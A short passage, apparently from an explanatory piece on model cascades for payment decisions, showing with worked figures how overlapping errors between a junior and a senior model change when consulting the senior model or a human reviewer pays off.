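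Shared errors also lower this threshold. If the senior model is right on only 70% of the cases the junior model doubts, the threshold falls from 91% to 66%. An operator that used the senior model's average accuracy would consult it far too often.

Past cases with known outcomes show how much two models' errors overlap. Suppose the first model got 180 of its 600 hardest payments wrong. A second model that corrects 100 of those mistakes but gets 40 of the other 420 payments wrong reduces the total by 60. One that corrects 50 and adds 50 leaves the total unchanged, even though the two models disagree on 100 payments. Sending those 100 payments to a person may still be worthwhile if the reviewer can tell which model is right.
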